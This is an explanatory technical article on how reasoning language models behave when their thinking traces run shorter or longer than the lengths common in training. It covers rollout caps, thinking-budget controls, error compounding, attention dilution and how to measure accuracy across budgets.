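# How reasoning models behave at thinking lengths rarely seen in training

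## Where a model's usual thinking lengths come from

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a thinking trace, before it gives an answer. On a competition algebra problem, it may write pages of equations, false starts and checks, then a marker that ends the trace, then a short solution. Thinking length is the number of tokens in the trace, where tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. It can range from a couple of sentences for a simple sum to tens of thousands of tokens for a hard problem.

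A model's trained range is the set of thinking lengths that were common in its training. Users can leave that range by cutting a trace off after a few hundred tokens or by letting it run far past anything the developer trained on, and the model may then behave differently. Three claims about this difference are often made together, although they need different evidence: that longer thinking can make answers worse, that the unfamiliar length causes the damage rather than, say, the difficulty of the questions that draw long traces, and that the resulting behaviour is unpredictable. Nobody can test the second claim without some idea of which lengths a given model met in training, and developers publish less about that than one might expect.

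Two kinds of training set a model's usual thinking lengths. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects finished traces, usually from a stronger model or from people, and trains the model to predict each next token in them. The marker that closes a trace is one of those tokens, so the model also learns where traces end. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own attempts. A program checks each final answer, by comparing a number or by running code against test cases, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

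Most recipes use both, and lengths carry over from one stage to the next. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes its stages. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned a model on a few thousand traces, many of them cleaned-up R1-Zero output, and ran reinforcement learning on the result. That model generated about 600,000 new reasoning examples. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other kinds, fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the full set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The reasoning traces in that large fine-tuning set therefore had whatever lengths the earlier model produced, except that filtering removed some of them.

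### One training step under a rollout cap

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every training step. Each attempt has a maximum length, the rollout cap, which was 32,768 tokens in R1's first reinforcement stage. An attempt that reaches the cap is truncated, meaning it stops there even if it is unfinished.

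Next comes the scoring. In the simplest scheme a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. GRPO then compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in the other attempts. A clipping rule limits how far a single step can move the model, and an optional penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

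Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, three are correct, three finish with a wrong answer and two hit the cap. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so the correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.29 and the other five get about −0.77. The two truncated attempts are pushed down exactly as much as the wrong ones, even if one of them was a paragraph away from the right answer. The standard run in *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) works this way, using groups of eight and giving zero to any attempt that reaches the cap without an answer.

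If the cap is low enough, the learning signal disappears. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to hit a target. With a cap of 256 tokens, every attempt ran out of room. Because all the attempts failed alike, every advantage was zero. In a later version with a 1,024-token cap, truncation was about 3% and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

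More ordinary training runs fall between these extremes, and in them the model's responses tend to shorten to fit the cap. In *PAEC* (2026), a study of a reinforcement learning method, about a tenth of responses overran a 3,072-token cap at the start, and the share fell as training went on. The paper attributes this to the model adapting to the room available, which is what we would expect from the arithmetic above. Other pressures often affect length too. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compared caps of 4K, 8K and 16K tokens in a setup that also rewarded brevity, and outputs got shorter under all three. The 4K cap substantially harmed complex reasoning, and the developers settled on 16K.

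DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's cap on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400, and both response length and accuracy jumped. So only about the last fifth of the training steps could have included a response longer than 32,768 tokens.

### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

The context window is the most text a model can handle at once, input and output together. Developers advertise this number, but it is nearly useless as a guide to the thinking lengths a model saw in training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper for a family of open models, gives a window of up to 1 million tokens. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a stated window of 262,144 tokens. Yet *Reasoning Cache* (2026), a study of how to extend reasoning over many rounds, found that this model almost never writes a trace longer than 16,000 tokens. The paper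 suggests this is likely because developers train the model to read long documents but write much shorter outputs. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across the field, where models often train on texts of 128,000 tokens late in pretraining, after which the output length drops to about 32,000.

The maximum length allowed for fine-tuning traces can be far above the average. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per example when it fine-tuned R1, but its roughly 800,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports fine-tuning sequences of 256K tokens, but the developers packed them, joining several examples end to end to fill each sequence. The 256K figure is therefore an upper limit on trace length and doesn't indicate the typical length.

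Only reinforcement learning has a rollout cap. Setlur and colleagues use the term "training budget" for both this cap and the length of the longest fine-tuning trace, since each sets a limit beyond which the model has seen no examples. But the two limits affect the model differently. Fine-tuning trains it on complete traces that happen to be short, while reinforcement learning with a cap also exposes it to its own failed long attempts.

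Finally, when nothing interrupts the model, the length of its thinking depends on the question and can be well below every limit above.

Published figures on training length are incomplete even for open models. In its description of the reasoning stage, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the largest model was trained with GRPO on 3,995 questions for 170 steps, but it gives no cap on rollout length. The report does give output limits for evaluation: 32,768 tokens in general and 38,912 for the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Those limits show only how much output was allowed during testing, so they don't establish the training cap. Even less is public about closed models. Marjanović and colleagues (2025) listed OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as models whose implementation details were unknown, and *Reasoning Cache* (2026) noted that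 developers typically do not publish the exact training length.

Researchers who publish their training length cap often allow much longer outputs in evaluation. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, trained with a cap of 28,000 tokens and allowed up to 81,920 in evaluation.

| Training run | Rollout cap | Largest evaluation limit | Ratio |
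|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first reinforcement stage | 32,768 | 32,768 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, by Setlur and colleagues | up to 16k | 32k | 2 |
| *Dynamic Rollout Editing* | 28,000 | 81,920 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B on AIME, by Zavidnyi and colleagues | 4k or 8k | 64k | 16 or 8 |
| Gemma4-E2B on AIME, by Zavidnyi and colleagues | 1k or 2k | 16k | 16 or 8 |

These ratios describe only the latest round of training. Every run except R1 began from a model that its developer had already trained, possibly on much longer outputs. The model may therefore have been trained on 30,000-token outputs before, even if the latest round included none. Accuracy beyond the cap is a separate matter. Zavidnyi and colleagues use the term "budget internalization" for a learned tendency to gain little from the extra tokens where the starting model did gain.

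### The controls users have

A limit on total output is the crudest control. Generation stops when the model reaches the limit, so if the model is still thinking, it never gives an answer. A thinking budget limits only the thinking trace and leaves room for an answer afterwards.

The serving software usually enforces the budget. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a typical mechanism. The software counts tokens from the marker that opens the trace, and once the count reaches the budget, it tries to insert the closing marker at a line break. If no line break appears within a grace period of 500 tokens, it closes the trace anyway. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) tested a budget of 13K tokens with a grace period of 1,024 tokens and a total limit of 16,384, which leaves roughly 2,000 tokens for the answer. For Qwen3, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model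 must answer now, followed by the closing marker.

Model families differ in whether they are trained on interrupted thinking. According to the Qwen report, its models were not explicitly trained for it, and the ability to handle it emerged from fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano for it by cutting 3% of fine-tuning traces short at various points and keeping the original answer after the cut. Such examples address a problem seen in the earlier Nemotron Nano 2. Before it was trained on them, that model tended to make up for a short trace with a longer final answer, so the thinking budget moved some of the tokens into the answer without saving them.

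Users of open models can set a thinking budget even where the developer recommends none. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, has a setting for this. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used it to evaluate small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which on some prompts never closed their traces and filled the context window. Qwen publishes no official threshold for those sizes, so the evaluators chose 32K, which they call generous but arbitrary.

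OpenAI's open gpt-oss models accept named effort levels, such as medium and high, which influence how long the model thinks without setting an exact length. *Reasoning Cache* ran gpt-oss at high effort but still had to set a separate token limit, and chose 64,000 because these models write longer outputs. Qwen3 and Nemotron 3 Nano also let the user turn thinking off. Asking for a certain length in the prompt is less reliable. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 struggled to keep to a token budget stated that way.

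Budget forcing, introduced in s1, a 2025 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues, is the research version of these controls. To shorten thinking, the experimenter inserts the closing marker and a cue for the answer. To lengthen it, the experimenter deletes the closing marker and any answer that followed, adds a word such as "Wait", and has the model continue from there. Zavidnyi and colleagues did this up to four times per trace. Lengthening makes the model continue reasoning that it had already ended, so if its behaviour changes, either the extra length or this unusual situation could be the cause.

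### Two ways for a length to be rare

A thinking length can be rare in training overall or rare for a particular kind of question. For example, a model trained on competition mathematics might routinely write traces of 10,000 tokens, but it may never have written one that long about 5 + 4.

In DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, the average example had 7,436 tokens in code, 6,094 in mathematics, 2,739 in logic and 1,420 in the general category. Ten thousand tokens is about a third above the average for code and seven times the average for general questions. For sums like 1 + 1, DeepSeek deliberately produced short examples by prompting another model with sample traces of two or three sentences. The averages count the tokens of whole examples and don't show how many examples were much longer or shorter than average, so one would need the logs to find out how rare 10,000 tokens was.

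A developer who has them can compute both kinds of rarity with little more than counting. For long traces the useful quantity is the share that reached a given length $L$:

$$S(L) = \frac{\text{number of traces with at least } L \text{ tokens}}{\text{number of traces}}$$

and the same fraction within one kind of question $k$, written $S_k(L)$. Take an invented log of 10,000 attempts, 9,000 at competition problems and 1,000 at simple sums. Say 1,800 of the competition attempts reach 10,000 tokens and none of the sums do. Then $S(10{,}000)$ is 18%, which is not rare by any standard. For sums the share is zero, and with 1,000 attempts a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Where "rare" begins is a convention, so the share itself is worth reporting.

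Nearly every trace passes its 500th token, so $S(500)$ is close to 1, but very few may have ended by then. Someone who plans to force an early stop therefore needs the share of traces that ended at or before $L$, again overall and by kind.

A few counting decisions matter more than the formula. An attempt that hit an 8,000-token cap should count as 8,000 tokens, even though the model would have written more, because it trained on nothing past that point. A trace with no closing marker can be measured up to where generation stops, as *Dynamic Rollout Editing* does. The counts should cover every stage of training, including the starting model's if its logs survive. Plotting the correct attempts separately also helps, because a length can be common among all attempts but rare among those that training reinforced. *ExpThink* (2026), a study of how to shorten traces, suggests how wide that gap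 can be. Over about 55 training steps, the mean response fell from roughly 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct response so far, averaged over questions, fell from 5,500 to 1,000. Part of the second drop is automatic, because a running minimum can only go down, but the study does show that per-question lengths are easy to log.

Outsiders have to infer a model's training length from the lengths of its responses. *Reasoning Cache* explicitly estimates it as a length within which the model nearly always finishes. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the estimate was 16,000 tokens, because 99.17% of its responses to a set of competition problems finished within that length.

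Zavidnyi and colleagues knew the caps they trained with, so their results allow a rough check of how well output lengths reveal a cap. After training with caps of 1k and 2k, Gemma4-E2B averaged 1.05k and 1.90k tokens on AIME when allowed 16k, close to the caps. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 4.97k after a 4k cap and 6.22k after an 8k cap, so doubling the cap lengthened its responses by only a quarter. The researchers had chosen these caps to bind often. When a cap seldom binds, as may be true of a 32,768-token cap on a model that usually needs 5,000, the output lengths carry almost no information about it.

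Outsiders have even more trouble inferring which thinking lengths were rare in training for a given kind of question. They can run the model many times on simple sums and record how long it thinks before stopping on its own, which shows its current habits for that kind of question. But grouping questions by apparent difficulty may put the wrong ones together. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that trace length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data more than how much computation it needs. A long trace on an easy-looking question may just mean that the training data included few questions like it. Outsiders could not check this by reading the traces of a model such as o1, because OpenAI withheld them.

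## Why behaviour may change outside the trained range

Training logs show which thinking lengths were rare, but not whether a model behaves differently at those lengths. A model that reasons well for 10,000 tokens may not reason well for 50,000, for three main reasons. It may have learned to stop early, it may build on its own mistakes, and it may lose track of things it wrote long ago. Each problem would cause a different failure, so an evaluator can look for them separately.

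### A definition of extrapolation

*Reasoning Cache* defines extrapolation by comparing a model with itself. Let $H_{\text{train}}$ be the rollout cap used in training and $H_{\text{test}}$ a larger limit on output at test time. Write $\text{Acc}(H)$ for the model's expected accuracy on a set of test questions when no output may exceed $H$ tokens. The model extrapolates if

$$\text{Acc}(H_{\text{test}}) > \text{Acc}(H_{\text{train}}), \qquad H_{\text{test}} > H_{\text{train}}$$

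The test questions are the same on both sides, but they may differ from the training questions. A model can therefore fail to extrapolate because the questions are too hard for it, even if it can handle long traces.

A limit affects only the attempts that reach it. An attempt that finishes in 5,000 tokens is the same under a limit of 16,000 or 32,000. Suppose that a share $s$ of attempts runs past $H_{\text{train}}$, and that a fraction $c$ of those goes on to a correct answer before $H_{\text{test}}$. If a truncated attempt scores zero, then

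$$\text{Acc}(H_{\text{test}}) - \text{Acc}(H_{\text{train}}) = s \cdot c$$

If 10% of attempts overrun an output limit and 30% of those would eventually succeed, raising the limit enough to let them finish increases accuracy by 3 points. Apart from sampling noise, raising a plain output limit can't reduce accuracy. When accuracy falls as thinking gets longer, the software has usually either forced an answer at the lower limit, so that some interrupted attempts were already correct and could become wrong, or made the model continue past the point where it would have stopped.

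Setlur and colleagues tested several open models on AIME 2025 and found almost no gain in accuracy between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. This could be because few attempts ran past 16,000 tokens (a small $s$) or because many did but the extra tokens rarely helped (a small $c$), and the accuracy curve would look the same in both cases.

### Learning to stop early

*Reasoning Cache* argues that because truncated attempts earn no reward, the model learns to end its reasoning near the cap, and still does so when it later has more room. If this is the only cause, $s$ is small, accuracy is flat beyond the cap, and the traces look normal but stop too soon on hard questions.

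Training can also make responses longer. An attempt that finishes with a wrong answer contains the token that ends it, so when training lowers the probability of that attempt, it also lowers the probability of ending there. Setlur and colleagues found that the probability tends to move to continuations such as another check of the work, which makes responses longer. A truncated attempt has no end token, so training only makes the steps that used up the budget less likely. We therefore expect training with a low length limit to make models stop earlier and training with a high limit to make them continue longer, at least while they still get many questions wrong.

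The paper's experiments fit this fairly well. A model trained with a 4,000-token cap did best when tested at 4,000 tokens, but it gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000 and tended to stop early with wrong answers. A model trained with an 8,000-token cap made better use of larger limits. At a limit of 16,000, it beat a model trained at 16,000, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of optimising over long attempts. So a higher training cap doesn't automatically produce a model that is better at long thinking.

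### Building on its own mistakes

Accuracy can fall as thinking gets longer, even at lengths that were common in training. Suppose each step of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the model never corrects an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the chance of a flawless run then falls to one half after $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 at 99.9%.

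The stronger claim is that the error rate itself rises. A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it. If reinforcement learning capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens, then at token 50,000 the model is continuing a much longer stretch of its own reasoning than it ever did in that training. A mistake can make this text even less like the training text and the next mistake more likely. *Reasoning Cache* calls this distribution shift and notes that traces beyond the trained length are often repetitive and verbose.

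The standard mathematical argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. Let the learner err with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path. It makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it is completely lost from then on, it also loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps of a task of length $T$. The expected loss is

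$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1} \;\le\; \min(T,\ \epsilon T^2)$$

If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, and its first error spoils that step and every later one, it loses about half a step on average in a 100-step task. The average loss rises to 48 steps in a 1,000-step task and to about 3,700 in a 10,000-step task, more than a third of the total.

Those numbers depend on two pessimistic assumptions: the error rate covers only situations that the expert's behaviour leads to, not how the learner copes elsewhere, and the learner never recovers from a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) confirms that the quadratic bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically. It also gives a lower bound on performance loss under more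 favourable assumptions. Suppose $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, and a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the cost of finishing the task if the expert takes over afterwards. Then the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 5$ and the same one-in-10,000 error rate, the extra cost over 10,000 steps is at most 5, instead of 3,700.

Fine-tuning a reasoning model on collected traces resembles the pessimistic case, because the model learns from text it didn't write and then has to continue its own. Reinforcement learning is closer to the more favourable case, because it trains the model on its own attempts, including the mistakes. But this holds only up to the cap, beyond which the model is again conditioning on text that training never covered. The comparison is loose because both theorems assume that training and testing use tasks of the same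 length, so neither describes a model that runs for longer than it did in training.

Later theory has also weakened the idea that errors must build up in models that write one token at a time. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain that the error need not grow with length if the model can represent the source of its training text exactly. This guarantee, too, covers only sequences as long as those in training. If the model can't represent the source exactly, the mismatch between its sequences and the source's can grow in proportion to length, even when a much better model of the same type exists. One of their examples is a weak student model that learns from a strong teacher, as many small reasoning models do when they are trained on a stronger model's traces.

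If compounding errors are the problem, errors per step should rise after the training cap, with the largest rise in traces that already contain mistakes. Replacing a flawed early part of a trace with a correct one of equal length should restore much of the accuracy.

### Losing track over long distances

A model can also make mistakes even when everything it has written so far is correct. Current language models retrieve earlier information through attention. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the model can't concentrate the weight on the few tokens that matter, those tokens get a smaller share as the trace grows.

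Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, analyse this dilution in a deliberately tiny Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network gets two symbols and must say whether they belong to the same chain. Its trace lists the second symbol's chain, so the task comes down to noticing whether the first symbol turns up in the list. Under simplifying assumptions, in which attention amounts to an average over all $L$ tokens, the chance of a correct judgement is at most

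$$\frac{1}{2} + O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{w}}{L}\right)$$

where $w$ is the width of the network. Making the sequence ten times longer cuts the bound on its advantage over guessing by a factor of ten.

The bound limits how well the network can do at a given length, including lengths it trained on. Dilution therefore supports the claim that longer thinking can hurt, but it doesn't explain why the damage would begin at the training cap.

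Most Transformers encode each token's position in the text, and they may behave unreliably at positions that never occurred in training. The relevant limit is probably the longest text the model read in training rather than the reasoning budget, since reading a long document also exercises those positions. Setlur and colleagues estimate that this limit is around two to four times the reasoning budget, so unfamiliar positions are a poor explanation for problems just past the budget but a better one for problems at several times that length.

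Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of earlier errors from the effect of long context. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

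The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so long context alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

When models could think before answering, mistakes planted in earlier turns of a conversation no longer affected them. This is good evidence against the view that errors must compound in any long sequence of model output. It is weaker evidence about a reasoning trace that runs past its length cap, because the mistakes there are part of the same reasoning the model is trying to continue.

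The more recent *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models write down a counter and read it back at every step, with blocks of extra text inserted in between. The blocks hurt the counter far more than the processing within each step, which suggests that keeping track of a value fails first. An evaluator who suspects this kind of failure might therefore look for long traces in which each calculation is right but uses a value the model has carried forward incorrectly.

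### The case for carrying on

A model may still reason well beyond the lengths it was trained on, just as a person who knows long division can divide a 50-digit number without ever having tried one that long. *Reasoning Cache* grants that unfamiliar text past the cap isn't a problem if the model has learned a true "operator", a step it can chain as many times as the problem requires. But the paper doubts whether reinforcement learning on a fixed set of questions teaches such an operator.

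Setlur and colleagues have a simple model of how thinking beyond the trained length could help. The reasoning model guesses an answer, checks it, and guesses again if it was wrong. Each guess fails with probability $p$, the guesses are independent, and the checking is perfect. The chance that all $k$ guesses fail is $p^k$. With $p = 0.8$, it is 0.41 after four guesses and 0.03 after sixteen. At 2,000 tokens per guess, four guesses take 8,000 tokens and sixteen take 32,000, so a model trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens should fail far less often when allowed 32,000.

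This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If each guess instead fails with probability 0.6 on half the questions and always fails on the other half, the average failure rate of a single guess is still 0.8. But the overall chance of failure is 0.56 after four guesses and 0.50 after sixteen, because the extra guesses go almost entirely to questions the model can't solve.

The model's ability to check its answers matters at least as much. Setlur and colleagues note that if a model can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, more guesses bring little benefit and only better first guesses help. They compared two tasks using a small Llama model. In Countdown, checking a proposed equation is much easier than finding one, and models trained with caps of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at test limits 8 to 16 times as large. In multiplication of long numbers, where the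 model had little ability to check its own work, a limit 16 times as large improved accuracy by no more than about 2%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on multiplication traces that included checks, and after reinforcement learning this version did benefit from longer limits. This supports their explanation, although the fine-tuning also exposed the model to another model's traces, so checking may not be the only thing that changed. Results are more modest for ordinary mathematics, where *Reasoning Cache* reports that with earlier training methods designed for extrapolation, performance levelled off at about three to four times the training cap.

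### What imperfect checking does to the curve

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show what happens when the checking is fallible. Imagine that a model has an answer and goes over it repeatedly. On each pass it corrects a wrong answer with probability $a$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. If $q_t$ is the probability that the answer is right after $t$ passes, then

$$q_{t+1} = (1-b)\,q_t + a\,(1-q_t)$$

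Accuracy stops changing when the corrections balance the spoiled answers, which happens at

$$q^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, accuracy tends to 0.8 whatever its starting value. More passes raise accuracy on a question where the model starts at 0.2 and lower it on one where the model starts at 0.9. So longer thinking can lower accuracy on easy questions even if the model checks as well on the hundredth pass as on the first.

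With $b = 0$ and $a = 0.2$, we get the $p^k$ model back, since the first guess plus $t$ passes makes $t+1$ guesses. A peak followed by a decline appears if $a$ falls and $b$ rises as the trace gets longer. In the last column of the table, $a$ starts at 0.20 and drops by 0.01 with each pass, while $b$ starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.01.

| Passes after the first answer | Perfect checking ($a=0.2$, $b=0$) | Constant error ($a=0.2$, $b=0.05$) | Checking gets worse |
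|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

In the last column, accuracy peaks at the seventh pass. By then, the level it is moving toward has fallen from 0.95 to 0.67. At the eighth pass, that level drops below the accuracy already reached, and from then on each pass introduces more errors than it corrects.

This illustration does not involve a training cap. Compounding errors beyond the cap could make checking worse, but dilution could do so at any length. A peak in accuracy is therefore evidence that longer thinking can hurt, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar length is the cause. If it were, we would expect the peak to move when the developer trains an otherwise identical model with a different cap.

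### Longer proofs than in training

Tong and colleagues ran the most direct controlled test. They built a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "implies", each with a proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned existing language models either to write out the proof before giving the verdict (trace models) or to give the verdict immediately (direct models). Both kinds were trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, then tested on statements with longer proofs.

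The trace models usually did better on the two broad families of statements, which were varied and generally had short proofs, while the direct models did better on the two narrow families, which needed longer chains of reasoning. On the deepest family, variations on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share), the direct version of a 7-billion-parameter model led by as much as 50 percentage points. The pattern held for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.

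This poses a problem for the view that a learned procedure carries over. The training proofs all came from one deterministic search method, which tries alternatives in a fixed order and backtracks when it gets stuck. It is hard to think of training data that demonstrates a reusable procedure more clearly, yet the trace models could not reliably continue it on the deep problems. They typically failed by continuing to write without reaching a verdict, which suggests that training on short traces doesn't always make models stop too early. When they did reach a verdict, they generally made fewer errors than the direct models.

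Unfamiliar length may not have been the cause. Dividing the tokens in each family by the number of statements gives averages of about 400 and 1,050 tokens for the broad families, and 9,000 and nearly 20,000 for the narrow ones. All the trace models had to write proofs longer than those they trained on, but they had serious trouble where the proofs were long in absolute terms. This looks more like a problem with long text in general than with leaving the trained range, though the families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

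The size of the gap also needs careful interpretation because a direct model can often guess correctly between two verdicts, while a proof that never ends earns nothing. A summary of the study, the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), attributes the results to dilution, but the paper derives dilution only for the tiny network and says that other mechanisms may operate in the language models. Those models also learned from fixed formal proofs, without reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to models that developed their own way of reasoning.

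### Networks that repeat a step

Looped Transformers offer a simpler setting for the same question. They apply the same layers repeatedly, feeding the output back in, so the length of their reasoning is measured in loops rather than text. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such networks with different numbers of loops on synthetic tasks. Adding loops soon stopped improving accuracy on familiar kinds of input but kept improving it on unfamiliar kinds. They found the same pattern when they raised the token cap in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the unfamiliar questions came from different topics.

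Their explanation is that many solutions can fit the training data, and more repetition in training favours the ones that work more generally. If so, a cap just large enough for good validation scores may leave the model with a shortcut instead of a general procedure. But these experiments vary the number of steps during training, so they don't show what happens when someone adds steps afterwards.

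One of the paper's theoretical examples shows how a learned function can fail when it runs for more steps than in training. A set of numbers is arranged in a circle, and the target is to move each number one place round. The learner looks for a function that does this when applied $k$ times, and training covers every number except one. With $k = 1$, the learner can fit the training data perfectly and still be wrong about the missing number. For most large values of $k$, in circles of a suitable size, the only function that fits is right for every number. But applying that function $2k$ times moves every number two places round instead of one, so every answer is wrong.

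In another of the paper's examples, a small network can learn to carry out gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate little by little. With a small enough step size, extra steps bring the estimate closer to the answer or leave it where it is. Both networks have learned a step that they can repeat indefinitely, but only gradient descent settles on the answer. Similarly, a reasoning model that has learned a reusable step can safely continue only if further steps don't change a right answer, or if it detects that it has reached the answer and stops.

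## Measuring accuracy across thinking budgets

An evaluator can measure whether a model benefits from extra thinking by running a budget sweep, which tests the same model on the same questions at several thinking budgets. The sweep should cover the starting model as well as the trained one. If the trained model's accuracy doesn't improve between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, the questions may not need more than 16,000. But if the starting model gains 40 points over the same range, longer thinking does help on these questions, and training has reduced the model's ability to benefit from it.

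### Setting up a sweep

Doubling the budget at each step covers a wide range with few points. For a rollout cap of 8k tokens (k means 1,024), budgets of 2k, 4k, 8k, 16k, 32k and 64k give two points below the cap and three above it. Zavidnyi and colleagues, at the software company JetBrains, used these six budgets for Qwen3.5-4B. The largest budget has to be large enough for the starting model to finish nearly all its attempts, or the sweep will understate how much accuracy was lost in training. If the developer hasn't published the cap, the evaluator can centre the sweep on the length within which the model nearly always finishes.

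Plain output limits don't require a separate run for each budget. The limit has no effect on the text that comes before it, so the evaluator can generate every attempt once at the largest budget, save it, and work out afterwards what a smaller budget would have done. Say there are $n$ questions with $m$ attempts at each. Attempt $j$ at question $i$ has length $L_{ij}$, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. At budget $B$, the accuracy $A$, mean tokens used $T$ and truncation rate $U$ are

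$$A(B) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[L_{ij} \le B], \qquad T(B) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} \min(L_{ij}, B), \qquad U(B) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[L_{ij} > B]$$

An attempt that is still unfinished at the largest budget counts as truncated at every budget. Reusing one run for all six budgets saves a lot of computation. The starting Qwen3.5-4B used 27.3k tokens per attempt on AIME at the 64k budget, while separate runs at all six budgets would have used about 77k in total. This method doesn't work for anything that changes the text, such as an effort setting, a budget stated in the prompt, or software that closes the trace and prompts for an answer. Those cases need new generation, at least from the point of intervention.

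Results should include accuracy, truncation rate and mean response length, because a low score with a high truncation rate may reflect only the token limit. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. At a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 51.6% and 59% of its responses were cut off. At 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2% and almost no responses were cut off. A second sweep went up to 4,096 tokens, where the mean response was 293 tokens, compared with 290 at the 1,024 limit. Quadrupling the limit thus raised the mean length by about 1%. Because the mean can hide a few very long attempts, Verma recommends also reporting the median and high percentiles, as well as counting thinking tokens separately from answer tokens.

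The program that extracts the final answer from a response can also distort a sweep. Verma scored one fixed set of outputs with three plausible extraction rules and got accuracies of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. The risk is greater at small budgets, where a loose rule may count a number from the middle of an unfinished calculation as the answer. In a run of Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on and a 256-token limit, no response reached an answer, yet the model scored 8.4%, presumably from numbers in the unfinished thinking.

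### Telling unfinished from unable

An attempt cut off by the token limit scores zero no matter how close the model was to finishing, so the resulting accuracy can be misleading. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), at a 512-token limit on mathematics questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.9% with thinking on and 93.1% with thinking off. Models with 9 and 27 billion parameters scored only 15.5% and 18.4% with thinking on, although both scored above 93% without it. Judged by the thinking scores alone, the larger models would seem worse at mathematics.

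The 8-billion-parameter model finished 37.4% of its attempts within the limit, and 99.0% of those were correct, compared with 31.8% of the truncated attempts. Attempts that finish early tend to be on easy questions, so the 67-point gap can't be attributed to truncation alone.

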